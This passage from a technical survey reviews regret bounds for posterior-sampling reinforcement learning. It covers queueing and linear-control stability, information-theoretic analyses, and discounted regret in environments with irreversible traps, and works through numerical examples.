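*Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Adler and Subramanian, 2024) extends TSDE to countably many states. Each state consists of the lengths of d queues, and the total number of jobs can rise by at most m per step. The cost must grow without bound as the queues get longer, but no faster than a polynomial.

Their central assumption is geometric ergodicity: from any starting state, the probabilities of the queue lengths approach a fixed long-run distribution exponentially fast. To verify this, one looks for a Lyapunov function V, which assigns every state a number of at least 1. Outside some finite set of states, the expected value of V after one step must be at most ζV(x), for a constant ζ below 1. With the old machine, V(x) = 1.1^x passes the test, because the expected value changes by a factor of

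0.225 × 1.1 + 0.275 / 1.1 + 0.5 = 0.9975.

With the slow new machine no function passes, because the queue may never empty again.

The assumption covers every pair of a model the prior allows and a policy optimal for some model in the prior. In the example, one bad pair out of four is enough to violate it. A single ζ below 1 must also work for all pairs, so the prior can't include service rates arbitrarily close to the arrival rate. A further condition requires a polynomial Lyapunov function for each pair, which gives tighter limits on the time a long queue takes to clear.

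The algorithm uses TSDE's two stopping rules, but once one of them applies, it keeps the current policy until all queues are empty before redrawing. The bias of the empty state is zero in every model, so changing policies there adds no regret, and the proof needs no bound on the span.

This waiting rule makes stability essential because it can trap the agent even when the environment has no trap. In the example, the first episode should end after one step. If the agent has wrongly drawn the fast machine, a job is waiting by then with probability 1/2, and from one job the queue never empties with probability 1/3. The agent therefore has a 1/6 chance of never redrawing, although a few dozen observations would reveal the error. When this happens, it accumulates about 5 million penalty points over 10,000 steps, compared with 50,000 under the best policy.

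Under their assumptions, Adler and Subramanian prove a Bayesian regret bound of

Õ( d m^d √(AT) ).

The number of states does not appear in the bound because the agent visits only a few of them. The proof shows that the longest queue grows only like log T. Counting all the states within reach in T steps, about (mT)^d, would give a useless bound of order T^(d + 1/2). With the old machine, the long-run probability of finding x or more jobs is (10/11)(9/11)^(x−1). This falls to about one in 10,000 at 46 jobs and one in a million at 69.

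However, the logarithmic factors in the bound are large. For a single queue with a linear cost and a quadratic Lyapunov function, they include log⁶ T. At T = 10,000, log⁶ T is about 610,000, while √T is 100. The short form of the rate also omits constants that depend on the Lyapunov functions.

The experiments use two queueing systems, each with two servers of unknown speed. In one, the servers share a queue, and the best policy uses the slower server only when the number of jobs exceeds a threshold. In the other, each server has its own queue, and the agent looks for the best policy that compares weighted queue lengths. Over 2,000 runs, regret grew sublinearly in both systems and was higher when jobs arrived more often. It grew no faster than the regret of two older methods, one of which forces exploration at fixed times while the other favors models with low costs. The priors satisfied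 the stability conditions, so these experiments don't show what happens when a sampled policy is unstable.

### Linear systems with quadratic cost

In control engineering, the state is usually a list of real numbers such as positions and speeds. With one state variable x and one control u, a linear system follows

x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t,

where w_t is normally distributed noise, and each step costs q x_t² + r u_t². With more variables, a, b, q and r become matrices. An agent that knows them should set u_t = −g x_t, for a gain g that depends on the model.

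*Learning-based Control of Unknown Linear Systems with Thompson Sampling* (Ouyang, Gagrani and Jain, 2017) applies TSDE to such systems when a and b are unknown. One of its test systems has a = 1.5, b = 0.5, q = 2 and r = 1. The best gain is 2, so apart from the noise, each step multiplies the state by 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. Another test system differs only in having a = 0.9, and its best gain is 0.84. If the agent draws the second model when the first is true, the factor becomes 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.84 = 1.08. The state then grows about 2,000-fold in 100 steps, and the cost grows about four-million-fold.

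Such growth also means that a high-probability regret bound may not bound the expected regret. In a finite MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, a failure with probability 1/T adds at most 1 to the expected regret, because regret over T steps can't exceed T. Regret in a linear system has no such limit, so Ouyang and colleagues bound the expected regret directly.

They assume that every controller the agent might sample stabilizes the true system, with a factor of at most δ < 1. With one state variable, the state can then never exceed the largest noise so far divided by 1 − δ. The largest of T normal noise terms grows only like √(log T), so the states stay small, and the rest of the proof follows the finite case. The Bayesian regret is

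Õ( √T / (1 − δ)^2.5 ).

For δ = 0.99, the factor in front of √T is 100,000.

In the simulations, the agent sampled only models whose controllers kept the true system's factor below a chosen limit. Choosing these models requires knowing the true system, so the tests gave the agent more information than it would have in practice. With a limit of 2 the assumption fails, yet regret still grew sublinearly over 500 runs, probably because a growing state makes errors in the sampled model easier to detect. At x = 100, the models with a = 0.9 and a = 1.5 predict next states that differ by 60, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

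With several state variables, the theorem has a gap. Its assumption limits the spectral radius of the controlled system, which is the largest absolute eigenvalue and determines growth in the long run. The proof treats this number as a limit on growth in a single step. Consider two controlled systems:

P: (x, y) → (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y)

Q: (x, y) → (0.5x, 10x + 0.5y).

P and Q both have a spectral radius of 0.5, so applying either one repeatedly shrinks every state toward zero. But P takes (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), and Q takes that to (5, 100.25). If an agent alternates between them, the state grows about a hundredfold every two steps.

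*A modified Thompson sampling-based learning algorithm for unknown linear systems* (Gagrani, Sudhakara and colleagues, 2021) restates the original assumption as a limit on single-step growth and then relaxes it. Its version of TSDE keeps each controller for a minimum number of steps, long enough for the temporary growth to die out. Eight steps would be enough for P and Q. A common limit below 1 on the spectral radius is then sufficient. With n state variables and p controls, the Bayesian regret is Õ((n + p)√(nT)). The limit must still hold for all pairs of model and controller, although regret also grew like √T in the paper's simulations that violated it.

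*Thompson Sampling Achieves Õ(√T) Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Kargin, Lale and colleagues, 2022) removes the condition on pairs and requires only that each candidate model have a controller that stabilizes it. At first the agent adds random noise to its controls so that its data cover every direction of the state space. Once its estimates are precise enough, every controller it samples stabilizes the true system, and it stops adding noise. It samples a new controller at fixed intervals, because frequent switching could still make the state grow.

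In the system with a = 1.5 and unit noise, the algorithm would add control noise with a variance of at least 8. Even with the best gain, this noise raises the average cost from 8 points per step to 32, so the noisy phase must be short compared with T. The resulting √T bound holds with high probability for each fixed system, so it is a worst-case result rather than a Bayesian one. In general, the bound contains the factor (n + p)^(n+p), because the state may grow greatly before the agent gains control. With three state variables and three controls, this factor is 46,656. If the matrix that describes the optimally controlled system is invertible, a much shorter noisy phase is enough and the factor becomes polynomial in n and p.

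### Gaussian-process models

*Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about stabilizing policies. The next state is f(s, a) plus normal noise, and the unknown function f has a Gaussian-process prior. Under this prior, the values of f at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and a function called the kernel gives their covariances. The agent knows the reward function, and rewards and actions are bounded.

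Stability comes from the prior, because its kernel must be bounded, so the prior variance of f is at most some constant C at every point, however far from the origin. In a linear model with an unknown coefficient a, by contrast, the variance of ax grows like x².

The proof bounds the states one step at a time. If the current state lies within a distance R of the origin, the largest value of f over that region is typically of order √(d log R), where d now counts the state and action variables together. The next state's distance from the origin is at most this value plus the size of the noise. Because √(log R) grows slowly with R, the radius stays controlled when the argument is repeated. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, all the states visited lie within a radius of order √(d log T), whatever algorithm the agent uses. With d = 4 and all other constants equal to 1, the radius is about 1,060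 after 2,000 steps and 1,380 after two million.

The Bayesian regret is then

O( H √( d I_T T log T ) ),

where I_T is the expected information that the visited states and actions provide about f. Without a bound on the states, standard limits on I_T grow in proportion to T, which would make the regret bound linear in T. For very smooth functions, with a squared exponential kernel, regret grows like √T up to logarithms. Rougher functions are harder to learn. With d = 4 and kernels from the Matérn family, the bound grows like T^0.72 for fairly smooth functions and T^0.9 for very rough ones. In a navigation task with 100 episodes of 20 steps, Flynn and colleagues measured growth close to these rates.

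The theorem relies on episodes of fixed length H, after which the environment resets. The resets aren't needed to keep the states bounded, since the radius doesn't depend on H. But an environment with bounded states can still have near-traps, which are regions the agent rarely leaves. Suppose f sends positive states to +5 and negative ones to −5, whatever the agent does, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The state then crosses zero about once in 3.5 million steps. If only one side gives a reward, an agent on the other side needs the reset to reach it in a reasonable time.

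Linear kernels are unbounded, so the theorem doesn't cover linear systems. Flynn and colleagues expect that a comparable result for such kernels would have to restrict the agent to stabilizing policies.

### Stability compared with weak communication

Weak communication with a bounded span, as in TSDE's original theorem, is a condition on each model separately. It guarantees that the agent can recover under some policy, losing at most B in reward. It doesn't limit what happens while the agent follows one model's policy in another model, but no such limit is needed when rewards lie between 0 and 1. When costs are unbounded, the theorems for queues and the Bayesian ones for linear systems require that the agent recover under every policy it might sample. The heaven-and-hell example fails both kinds of condition. Both versions of the queue are communicating, so only a condition on how one version's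 policy behaves in the other can rule out the danger.

Stability depends on the policies, so restricting them can sometimes restore it without changing the environments. Suppose the agent may use the new machine only while the queue has at most 10 jobs. All four pairs are then stable, and if the new machine is fast, the restriction matters only about 0.015% of the time. Adler and Subramanian prove that their bound also holds for a restricted set of policies, with regret measured against the best policy in the set.

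Even under a stable policy, recovery can be slow. If the new machine is slow and the agent uses it whenever the queue has 10 or fewer jobs, a queue with one job takes about 1,700 steps on average to empty. If the limit is 50 jobs, it takes about 19 billion. The policy still satisfies the stability condition, but an agent that waits for an empty queue before redrawing is effectively stuck with that policy.

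## Regret per unit of information gained

Most of the proofs so far count visits to states and actions, so the prior hardly affects their bounds. An agent that is almost certain of the best policy gets nearly the same guarantee as one that knows nothing. Information-theoretic proofs instead compare the regret in each period with how much the agent learns then about what is optimal. Their bounds shrink as the prior becomes more informative. The method was first used for bandits, which are MDPs with a single state.

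### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of an unknown quantity X with finitely many possible values is

H(X) = − Σ P(X = x) ln P(X = x).

H(·) denotes entropy, while H alone is still the length of an episode. Entropy is zero when X is certain. If X has n possible values, its entropy is at most ln n, reached when all values are equally likely. The answer to a fair yes-or-no question has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, or one bit.

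The mutual information between X and an observation Y is the amount by which Y reduces the entropy of X on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − E[ entropy of X after observing Y ].

In the first section's door example, the door opens with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.4 in the other, and the entropy starts at 0.693 nats. If the door opens, the probabilities of the two environments become 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy falls to 0.637. If it stays shut, they become 1/4 and 3/4, and the entropy falls to 0.562. The door opens with probability 0.6 overall, so the expected entropy afterwards is 0.607 and the mutual information is 0.086 nats, or about an eighth of a bit.

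By the chain rule, the total information that successive observations provide about X is the sum of what each provides given all the earlier ones. Since entropy can't fall below zero, this total can't exceed H(X), the entropy of X before any observations.

### The bound for bandits

In a bandit, the agent picks one of A actions at each step and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. Let A* be the action with the highest expected reward. Posterior sampling picks each action with exactly the posterior probability that it is A*. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, define the information ratio at step t as

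Γ_t = (expected regret at step t)² / I_t,

where I_t is the mutual information between A* and what the agent does and sees at that step. Both the regret and the information are expectations given the history so far. When the ratio is small, the agent incurs high regret only at steps where it learns a lot.

Suppose that Γ_t never exceeds some number Γ. Then the expected regret at step t is √(Γ_t I_t), which is at most √Γ √I_t. Adding up T steps and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

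regret ≤ √Γ × E[ √I_1 + … + √I_T ] ≤ √Γ × √( T × E[ I_1 + … + I_T ] ).

By the chain rule, the expected sum of the I_t is at most H(A*), the entropy of the best action under the prior. Therefore

regret ≤ √( Γ H(A*) T ).

Only uncertainty about the best action matters here. Even if the agent knows very little about its environment, H(A*) and the regret are both zero when one action is best in every case.

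It remains to bound Γ, and this is where the rule for choosing actions matters. Let p(a) be the posterior probability that action a is best, r(a) its expected reward, and r(a | b) its expected reward if b is the best action. Since posterior sampling chooses a with probability p(a),

expected regret = Σ p(a) [ r(a | a) − r(a) ],

I_t = Σ p(a) p(b) D(a, b),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of actions. D(a, b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of what the agent sees after taking a, one computed on the assumption that b is best and one without it. Pinsker's inequality states that [r(a | b) − r(a)]² is at most D(a, b)/2, so knowing which action is best can't change the expected reward much without also changing what the agent is likely to see. Squaring the regret and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

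(expected regret)² ≤ A Σ p(a)² [ r(a | a) − r(a) ]² ≤ A Σ p(a) p(b) [ r(a | b) − r(a) ]² ≤ (A/2) I_t.

The middle step adds the pairs with a ≠ b, whose terms are never negative. The ratio is therefore at most A/2 under any prior.

If ten actions are equally likely to be best, the entropy H(A*) is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and the regret over 10,000 steps is at most √(5 × 2.30 × 10,000) ≈ 339. If the prior instead gives one action a 90% chance of being best and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the entropy is 0.545 and the bound is 165.

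If the actions' rewards are related, the ratio can be much smaller than A/2. In a linear bandit, d unknown weights determine the expected rewards of all actions, so trying one action provides information about the others. Russo and Van Roy show that the ratio is at most d/2 in this case, regardless of the number of actions. If the agent sees after each step what every action would have earned, the ratio is at most a constant.

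The bound can still be far too high when the agent learns quickly. Suppose one of two levers always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, with equal odds on which is which. The first pull costs 1/2 in expectation and provides ln 2 of information, so

Γ = (1/2)² / ln 2 ≈ 0.36,

and the bound is √(Γ × ln 2 × T) = √T/2. After 10,000 steps this is 50, but the agent's regret is only 1/2, because it knows the answer after one pull. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is tight only when the information arrives at an even rate.

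### How much of the bound the ratio accounts for

Devraj, Van Roy and Xu (2021) investigate in *A Bit Better?* whether a tighter bound on the information ratio could remove the factor √(ln A) that the entropy contributes when all actions are equally likely to be best. They consider bandits where one action gives a reward of 1 with probability p + ε and the others do so with probability p. In some of these bandits, the ratio is at least A/20 at some step, whatever policy the agent uses. With p = 1/2, a very small ε and all actions equally likely to be best, a direct calculation gives a ratio of about (A − 1)/2 at the first step, so Russo and Van Roy's upper bound of A/2 is nearly exact.

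Devraj and colleagues describe an earlier proof that replaces entropy with Tsallis entropy, a measure of uncertainty based on the square roots of the probabilities. The proof gives a regret bound of √(2AT), which grows more slowly with A than √(½ A ln A × T) but is lower only when there are at least 55 actions.

The factor √(ln A) also comes from using the ratio's largest value for every step. In simulations by Devraj and colleagues, the ratio started near its upper limit and fell steadily. For the same family of bandits, they prove that posterior sampling's ratio at step t is at most 8 with probability at least 1 − √(8A/t)/ε. Since a wrong action adds only ε to the regret, the steps where the ratio is larger add a term of order √(AT), and the total regret is at most 6√(2AT).

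### Discounted regret

The same argument works when later rewards count for less. Let the discounted regret be the sum of γ^t times the expected regret at step t, starting from t = 0. This is the discounted reward lost compared with taking the best action from the start. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality now gives

E[ Σ γ^t √(Γ_t I_t) ] ≤ √( E[ Σ γ^(2t) Γ_t ] ) × √( E[ Σ I_t ] ).

The information over the whole run is still at most H(A*), and the weights γ^(2t) add up to 1/(1 − γ²). So if Γ_t never exceeds Γ,

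discounted regret ≤ √( Γ H(A*) / (1 − γ²) ).

For γ close to 1, 1 − γ² is almost 2(1 − γ), so half the effective horizon replaces T in the bound. With ten equally likely actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is 24, while the maximum possible loss is 100. With γ = 0.999, the maximum possible loss rises tenfold to 1,000, but the bound rises only to 76.

Regret can grow this slowly because a bad choice in a bandit doesn't change the available actions or their expected rewards, so each one loses the agent at most one point. The agent has to choose badly many times to lose a large share of the discounted reward, and it learns from its bad choices.

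This derivation is a special case of a theorem by Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*. Their version lets one replace A* with any other target action Ã, such as the first action the agent finds that is nearly optimal. If Ã earns δ less per step than A* on average, the bound becomes

δ / (1 − γ) + √( Γ H(Ã) / (1 − γ²) ),

where Γ is now a discounted average of the ratios for learning Ã. A less ambitious target costs δ at every step but may take far less information to identify.

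The main example is a bandit with infinitely many actions, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best possible reward is 1, but no action the agent tries will give exactly that, so posterior sampling tries a new action at every step. Its average reward is 1/2 per step, so its discounted regret is 1/(2(1 − γ)), or 50 for γ = 0.99. The bound based on A* doesn't apply, because H(A*) is infinite.

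Russo and colleagues propose a variant that returns to the earliest action whose expected reward in the sampled model is within ε of the best. In this example, it keeps the first action that pays at least 1 − ε. With ε = √(1 − γ), the discounted regret is at most 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, this bound is 10 and the exact regret is about 9.1. Their proof uses (1 − ε)/2 instead of (1 + ε)/2 as the average loss from a rejected action, but the bound still holds with the correct value.

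Posterior sampling's loss in this example grows in proportion to the effective horizon, even though there is no trap. Each mistake loses little reward, but the agent never stops exploring. In the heaven and hell example, the agent has only one bit to learn, but the mistake loses a lot of reward.

### From actions to policies

One can apply the method to episodic MDPs by treating each episode as a single period in which the agent chooses a policy and observes a sequence of H states, actions and rewards. The derivation of the bound √(Γ H(A*) T) doesn't depend on what the choices are, so with K episodes in place of T steps, the bound applies to PSRL's regret for any target whose entropy is finite.

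Bounding the ratio is harder. With S = 6, A = 2 and H = 20, there are 2^120 policies, so a bound proportional to the number of policies would be useless. The proof has to use the fact that all these policies pass through the same few states, so data collected under one policy help evaluate another. It therefore measures what the agent learns about the environment itself. This creates a second problem, because an environment whose probabilities can take a continuous range of values has infinite entropy.

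Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, solve this second problem for bandits. They divide the possible models into m cells, so that acting optimally for one model costs at most ε per step if another model in the same cell is the true one. The agent then needs to learn only which cell it is in, which takes at most ln m of information, and the regret is at most

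√( Γ T ln m ) + εT.

A linear bandit with d weights needs at most (1/ε + 1)^d cells, and the ratio is still at most d/2. With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the regret bound is about 1,620, regardless of the number of actions.

The proof compares posterior sampling with an imaginary agent that learns only a surrogate, a simplified model that depends on nothing but the cell and the history. This agent must have nearly the same regret as posterior sampling and obtain no more information about the cell. Dong and Van Roy find such surrogates with a lemma about two finite lists of numbers that share the same weights, here a list of rewards and a list of amounts of information. Some mixture of two positions always gives averages in both lists that are no higher than the full weighted averages.

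### The surrogate for MDPs and its correction

In 2019, Lu and Van Roy published an information-theoretic bound for PSRL that assumed a Dirichlet prior and other conditions. In 2022, Hao and Lattimore claimed the first such bound for finite MDPs without conditions on the prior. They adapted Dong and Van Roy's surrogates to obtain a rate of SAH²√K, up to logarithmic factors.

Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this adaptation fails. A cell of MDPs contains a continuum of environments, so the averages are integrals and the lemma about finite lists doesn't apply. They add that it isn't clear what the second list should contain. A later step squares both sides of an inequality whose left side may be negative, which isn't valid. For example, −3 is less than 2, but its square, 9, is greater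 than 4.

In the corrected proof, the surrogate for each cell is the posterior mean environment, whose transition probabilities and rewards are averages over the cell. A policy's value in this environment has to equal its average value over the cell, which requires the transition rules for different steps of the episode to be independent. Suppose an agent gets a reward only if it succeeds at two steps in a row. If both steps have the same unknown probability of success, either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal odds, the average chance of a reward is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34. In the mean environment, it is 0.5² = 0.25. If the two probabilities are independent, both calculations give 0.25.

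Moradipari and colleagues therefore assume that each step of the episode has its own rules, which are independent across steps under the prior. This excludes the usual model, in which the same rules apply at every step. They also give a surrogate that doesn't need independence. It can be any environment in the cell where PSRL's policy earns no more than its average over the cell. However, later parts of their proof still use the independence assumption.

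Their bound contains a quantity that plays the part of the span. In each environment, take the greatest difference that the current state can make to the optimal value at any step, and add the range of the random rewards. Let W be the root mean square of this number over the prior. It is never more than H + 1, and it can be much smaller if the agent can get quickly from any state to any other. With m cells of tolerance ε, the proof gives

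Bayesian regret ≤ W √( T ln m ) + Kε + T_0,

where T_0 doesn't depend on T. In a finite MDP, ln m is about SAH ln(1/ε), so the leading term is WH√(SAK), up to logarithms. This is smaller than Hao and Lattimore's rate by a factor of √(SA) when W is of order H.

### Where the factor √(SA) went

The improvement comes from considering the ratio late in the run. Let d(s, a) be the probability that the optimal policy is in state s and takes action a at a given step. The agent is uncertain about d because it is uncertain about the environment. Apart from a factor of W², the bound on the ratio is the sum of

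E[ d(s, a)² ] / E[ d(s, a) ]

over all states, actions and steps. Consider a bandit where each of A actions is equally likely to be the best. For each action, d is 1 with probability 1/A and otherwise 0, so every fraction equals 1 and the sum is A. This is the same factor A as in the bound A/2. Once the agent knows which action is best, d is 1 for that action and 0 for the others, and the sum falls to 1. In an MDP, the sum falls from as much as SAH to H as the posterior concentrates on the true environment.

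Moradipari and colleagues use Doob's consistency theorem to show that the posterior concentrates. The theorem doesn't give a rate, so the bound needs the burn-in term T_0. During the burn-in, the proof assumes that the agent may lose one point at every step. Most of the exploration happens then, so the bound gives little information about how much the agent loses by exploring. Moradipari and colleagues acknowledge that T_0 can be large and may dominate the bound in practice. For their family of bandits, Devraj and colleagues avoid such a term by proving how quickly the ratio falls.

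The theorem also assumes that unlimited data collected by PSRL would be enough to identify the true environment, and that in almost every environment, the optimal policy visits almost every state and takes almost every action there, at every step of the episode. An ordinary optimal policy takes only one action in each state, so it violates the second assumption whenever there is more than one action. Moradipari and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to policies that sometimes act at random, in environments where every transition is possible. Regret is then measured against the best of these policies, which itself loses reward by acting at random. The heaven and hell environment violates the second assumption because an agent in heaven can't visit hell.

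### Two priors with different difficulties

Goo and Hong show that multiplying the largest possible ratio by the largest possible entropy can give a bound for all priors that is far worse than any single prior requires. In their example, the first step of each episode takes the agent to one of A rooms at random. In each room, one action leads to a reward of 1 and the others lead to nothing. Under one prior, the same action is correct in every room, and all A actions are equally likely to be correct. Under the other prior, a separate coin toss for each room decides whether action 1 or action 2 is correct.

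For A = 100 and 1,000 episodes, the information-theoretic bound √(Γ × entropy × K) and the actual regret of PSRL are as follows.

| Prior | Information ratio | Entropy | Regret bound | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct action in every room | 17.5 | 4.6 | 284 | 49.5 |
| Separate coin toss for each room | 0.36 | 69.3 | 158 | 50 |
| Largest ratio with largest entropy | 17.5 | 69.3 | 1,101 | no such prior |

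Under the shared prior there is little to learn, but the regret per unit of information is high because each failure rules out only one of the remaining actions. Separate coin tosses leave much more to learn, though one visit to a room is enough to determine what to do there. The product of ratio and entropy is of order A in both cases, whereas the product of the two maxima is of order A²/ln A. The regret bound therefore grows by a factor of order √(S/log S), which is 3.9 in the table.

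Choosing a different target doesn't help in this example, because the correct actions determine everything unknown about the environment and vice versa. The information-theoretic bound remains valid for each prior, as long as both factors are computed under that prior. Goo and Hong's theorem avoids this factorization and attains the minimax rate with confidence sets.

### One bit in heaven and hell

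In heaven and hell, only the first action matters, so we can treat the whole run of T steps as one period. The expected regret is T/2. The first reward reveals which action was the right one, and both were equally likely, so the agent gains ln 2 of information. The information ratio is therefore

Γ = (T/2)² / ln 2 ≈ 0.36 T²,

and the bound for a single period is

√( Γ × ln 2 × 1 ) = T/2.

The inequality holds with equality, but the bound it gives is just the regret used to compute the ratio. This happens whenever a single period reveals everything, since √((R²/I) × I) = R for any regret R. The theorem is useful only if one can bound Γ without already knowing the regret. This is possible for bandits because no single choice can add more than one point of regret.

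The two levers from earlier in this section have the same prior as heaven and hell, and one choice again reveals the answer. Their ratio is 0.36, without the factor T². The entropy is ln 2 in both problems, whether a mistake loses one point or T points. Only the ratio reflects this difference, and in heaven and hell it is about 36 million for T = 10,000.

Treating each step as a separate period doesn't avoid the problem. The agent then incurs an expected regret of 1/2 on the first step and learns the whole bit from the reward, as with the levers. But an agent that has landed in hell keeps earning one point less per step than an agent in heaven while learning nothing more about the right choice, so its information ratio is infinite from then on.

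If the environment resets every H steps, the ratio in the first episode is 0.36H², and the regret bound over K episodes is H√K/2. If hell instead has the slow exit described in the first section, the expected regret over the whole run is about 50, so the ratio is about 3,700 however long the run lasts.

A more confident prior reduces the entropy but leaves the growth in T unchanged. If action 1 is the right one with probability 0.99, the entropy is 0.056 nats. Posterior sampling's regret is 0.0198T, as calculated in the first section, so the ratio is about 0.007T² and the bound again equals the regret.

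## Discounted regret when a mistake cannot be undone

In the heaven-and-hell environment, discounting caps the loss from a wrong first choice at 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points for γ = 0.99. This cap lets us prove sublinear regret even in environments with traps, but only if we define regret to take the agent's earlier mistakes as given.

### Comparing once or at every step

Write x_t for the agent's state at step t, starting from x_0. Let V*(x) be the highest discounted value that any policy can achieve from x in the true environment. Let V_t be the discounted reward that the learning agent can expect from step t onwards, given its history and including whatever it has yet to learn. Start-state discounted regret compares the two once, before the first action:

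V*(x_0) − V_0.

Visited-state discounted regret repeats the comparison in every state the agent reaches and adds up the results:

[ V*(x_0) − V_0 ] + [ V*(x_1) − V_1 ] + … + [ V*(x_{T−1}) − V_{T−1} ].

The Bayesian form of each measure is its average over the prior. Start-state regret doesn't depend on T, because a single comparison covers the whole run. It can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies it by 1 − γ. This normalized regret lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as an average loss per step. Visited-state regret can be as large as T/(1 − γ), because its comparisons overlap and may count the same lost reward many times.

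### From counting mistakes to bounding regret

Visited-state regret grew out of research on sample complexity, which counts an agent's mistakes instead of adding up the value lost through them. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, calls an agent near-optimal at step t if V_t is within ε of V*(x_t), and bounds the number of steps at which it isn't. For fixed γ and ε, the bound is of order S²A up to logarithms, which is roughly the number of transition probabilities in the MDP, and it doesn't grow with T. Kakade drops the ergodicity assumption of an earlier guarantee of this kind, but points out that the agent may find a good policy only for the states it happens to visit.

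Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, improve the bound to

SA / ( ε² (1 − γ)³ ),

up to logarithms, if each action has at most two possible next states. Without this assumption, their bound gains another factor of S. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for every algorithm. With three states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the formula gives 6 million steps before constants and logarithms.

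The exponent is 3 instead of 4 because the proof takes variances into account. Suppose that a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and that the agent stays there with probability p = 0.995 and otherwise moves to a state where it remains almost forever without reward. The first state's value is about 1/(1 − γp) ≈ 67. Estimating this value with a standard error of 1 requires estimating p with a standard error of about 0.00023. A proof that uses only the bounds 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 must allow for a variance of 1/4 per observation, which requires 4.9 million visits. The true variance is p(1 − p) ≈ 0.005, so about 98,000 visits are enough.

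A limit on the number of mistakes also limits visited-state regret. Suppose the agent falls more than ε short of the optimal value at no more than N steps. It loses at most 1/(1 − γ) at each of those steps and at most ε at every other step, so its total regret is at most N/(1 − γ) + εT. With Lattimore and Hutter's N and the best choice of ε, this bound grows like T^(2/3).

Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, obtained √T by bounding regret directly. Their motivation was that an agent with little time should not have to compare itself with a policy that runs for ever. In their example, N states with a reward of −1 each separate a poor region from a rich one. An agent with only N steps has no reason to set out for the rich region, and a suitable γ makes staying optimal. Their measure, γ-regret, sums

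(1 − γ) V*(x_t) − r_t

over the run, where r_t is the reward the agent actually receives. It differs from visited-state regret multiplied by 1 − γ by at most 1/(1 − γ) in expectation, whatever T is.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) then closed the gap between Liu and Su's upper and lower bounds. The table below gives the rates for visited-state regret, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

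| Result | Type | Leading term |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter, converted | upper bound, at most two next states | (SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3) / (1 − γ)^(4/3) |
| Liu and Su | upper bound | √(SAT) / (1 − γ)^2.5 |
| Liu and Su | lower bound | √(SAT) / (1 − γ) + √(AT) / (1 − γ)^1.5 |
| He and colleagues | upper and lower bound | √(SAT) / (1 − γ)^1.5 |

Multiplying the last rate by 1 − γ gives √(SAT/(1 − γ)), which is the best episodic rate, √(HSAT), with the effective horizon in place of H.

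The constants in these bounds are again large. For S = 3, A = 2 and γ = 0.99, He and colleagues' upper bound at 95% confidence falls below the trivial bound of T/(1 − γ) only after about 6 × 10¹⁶ steps. Their lower bound, as stated, is positive only if the number of actions exceeds 1.6 billion times a factor that grows like log² T. Liu and Su's lower bound of order √(AT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 requires only 30 actions and two states.

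All of these upper bounds are worst-case bounds for optimistic algorithms, and none covers posterior sampling. The algorithm of He and colleagues, for example, initially sets every action's estimated value to 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value, and lowers its estimates as data come in.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, come closer to a Bayesian method. Their agent plans with the posterior mean of the transition probabilities and, where it is uncertain, replaces part of the expected reward with a reward for exploring. Their bound has the same leading term as He and colleagues', but that term dominates after about S³A/(1 − γ) steps instead of S³A²/(1 − γ)⁴. With the values above, these thresholds are 5,400 and about 11 billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their bound is also worst-case, and their agent doesn't sample from the posterior.

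### Heaven and hell under both definitions

None of these theorems assumes that the agent can recover from a mistake, so they all apply to heaven and hell. Suppose the agent receives no reward in s_0. Going to heaven is then worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ),

or 99 for γ = 0.99. Every algorithm picks the wrong action with probability 1/2 on average over the prior, so its expected start-state regret is

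γ / ( 2(1 − γ) ) = 49.5.

Visited-state regret is the same 49.5 at the first step. It doesn't grow after that, because no policy could do better from either heaven or hell. The average per step is therefore about 0.005 after 10,000 steps and approaches zero as T grows.

Liu and Su's γ-regret is the same whether the agent ends up in heaven or hell. At the first step it is 0.01 × 99 − 0 = 0.99, whichever action the agent takes. At every later step it is 1 − 1 = 0 in heaven and 0 − 0 = 0 in hell. As γ approaches 1, γ-regret approaches average-reward regret, but it still doesn't separate the two outcomes, because the benchmark becomes the best average reward from the state the agent has reached, which is zero in hell.

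He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and stay there, and that neither regret nor sample complexity guarantees of this kind ensure that it learns a good policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* lists their definition and Liu and Su's among the ways of assuming, in effect, that every error is recoverable.

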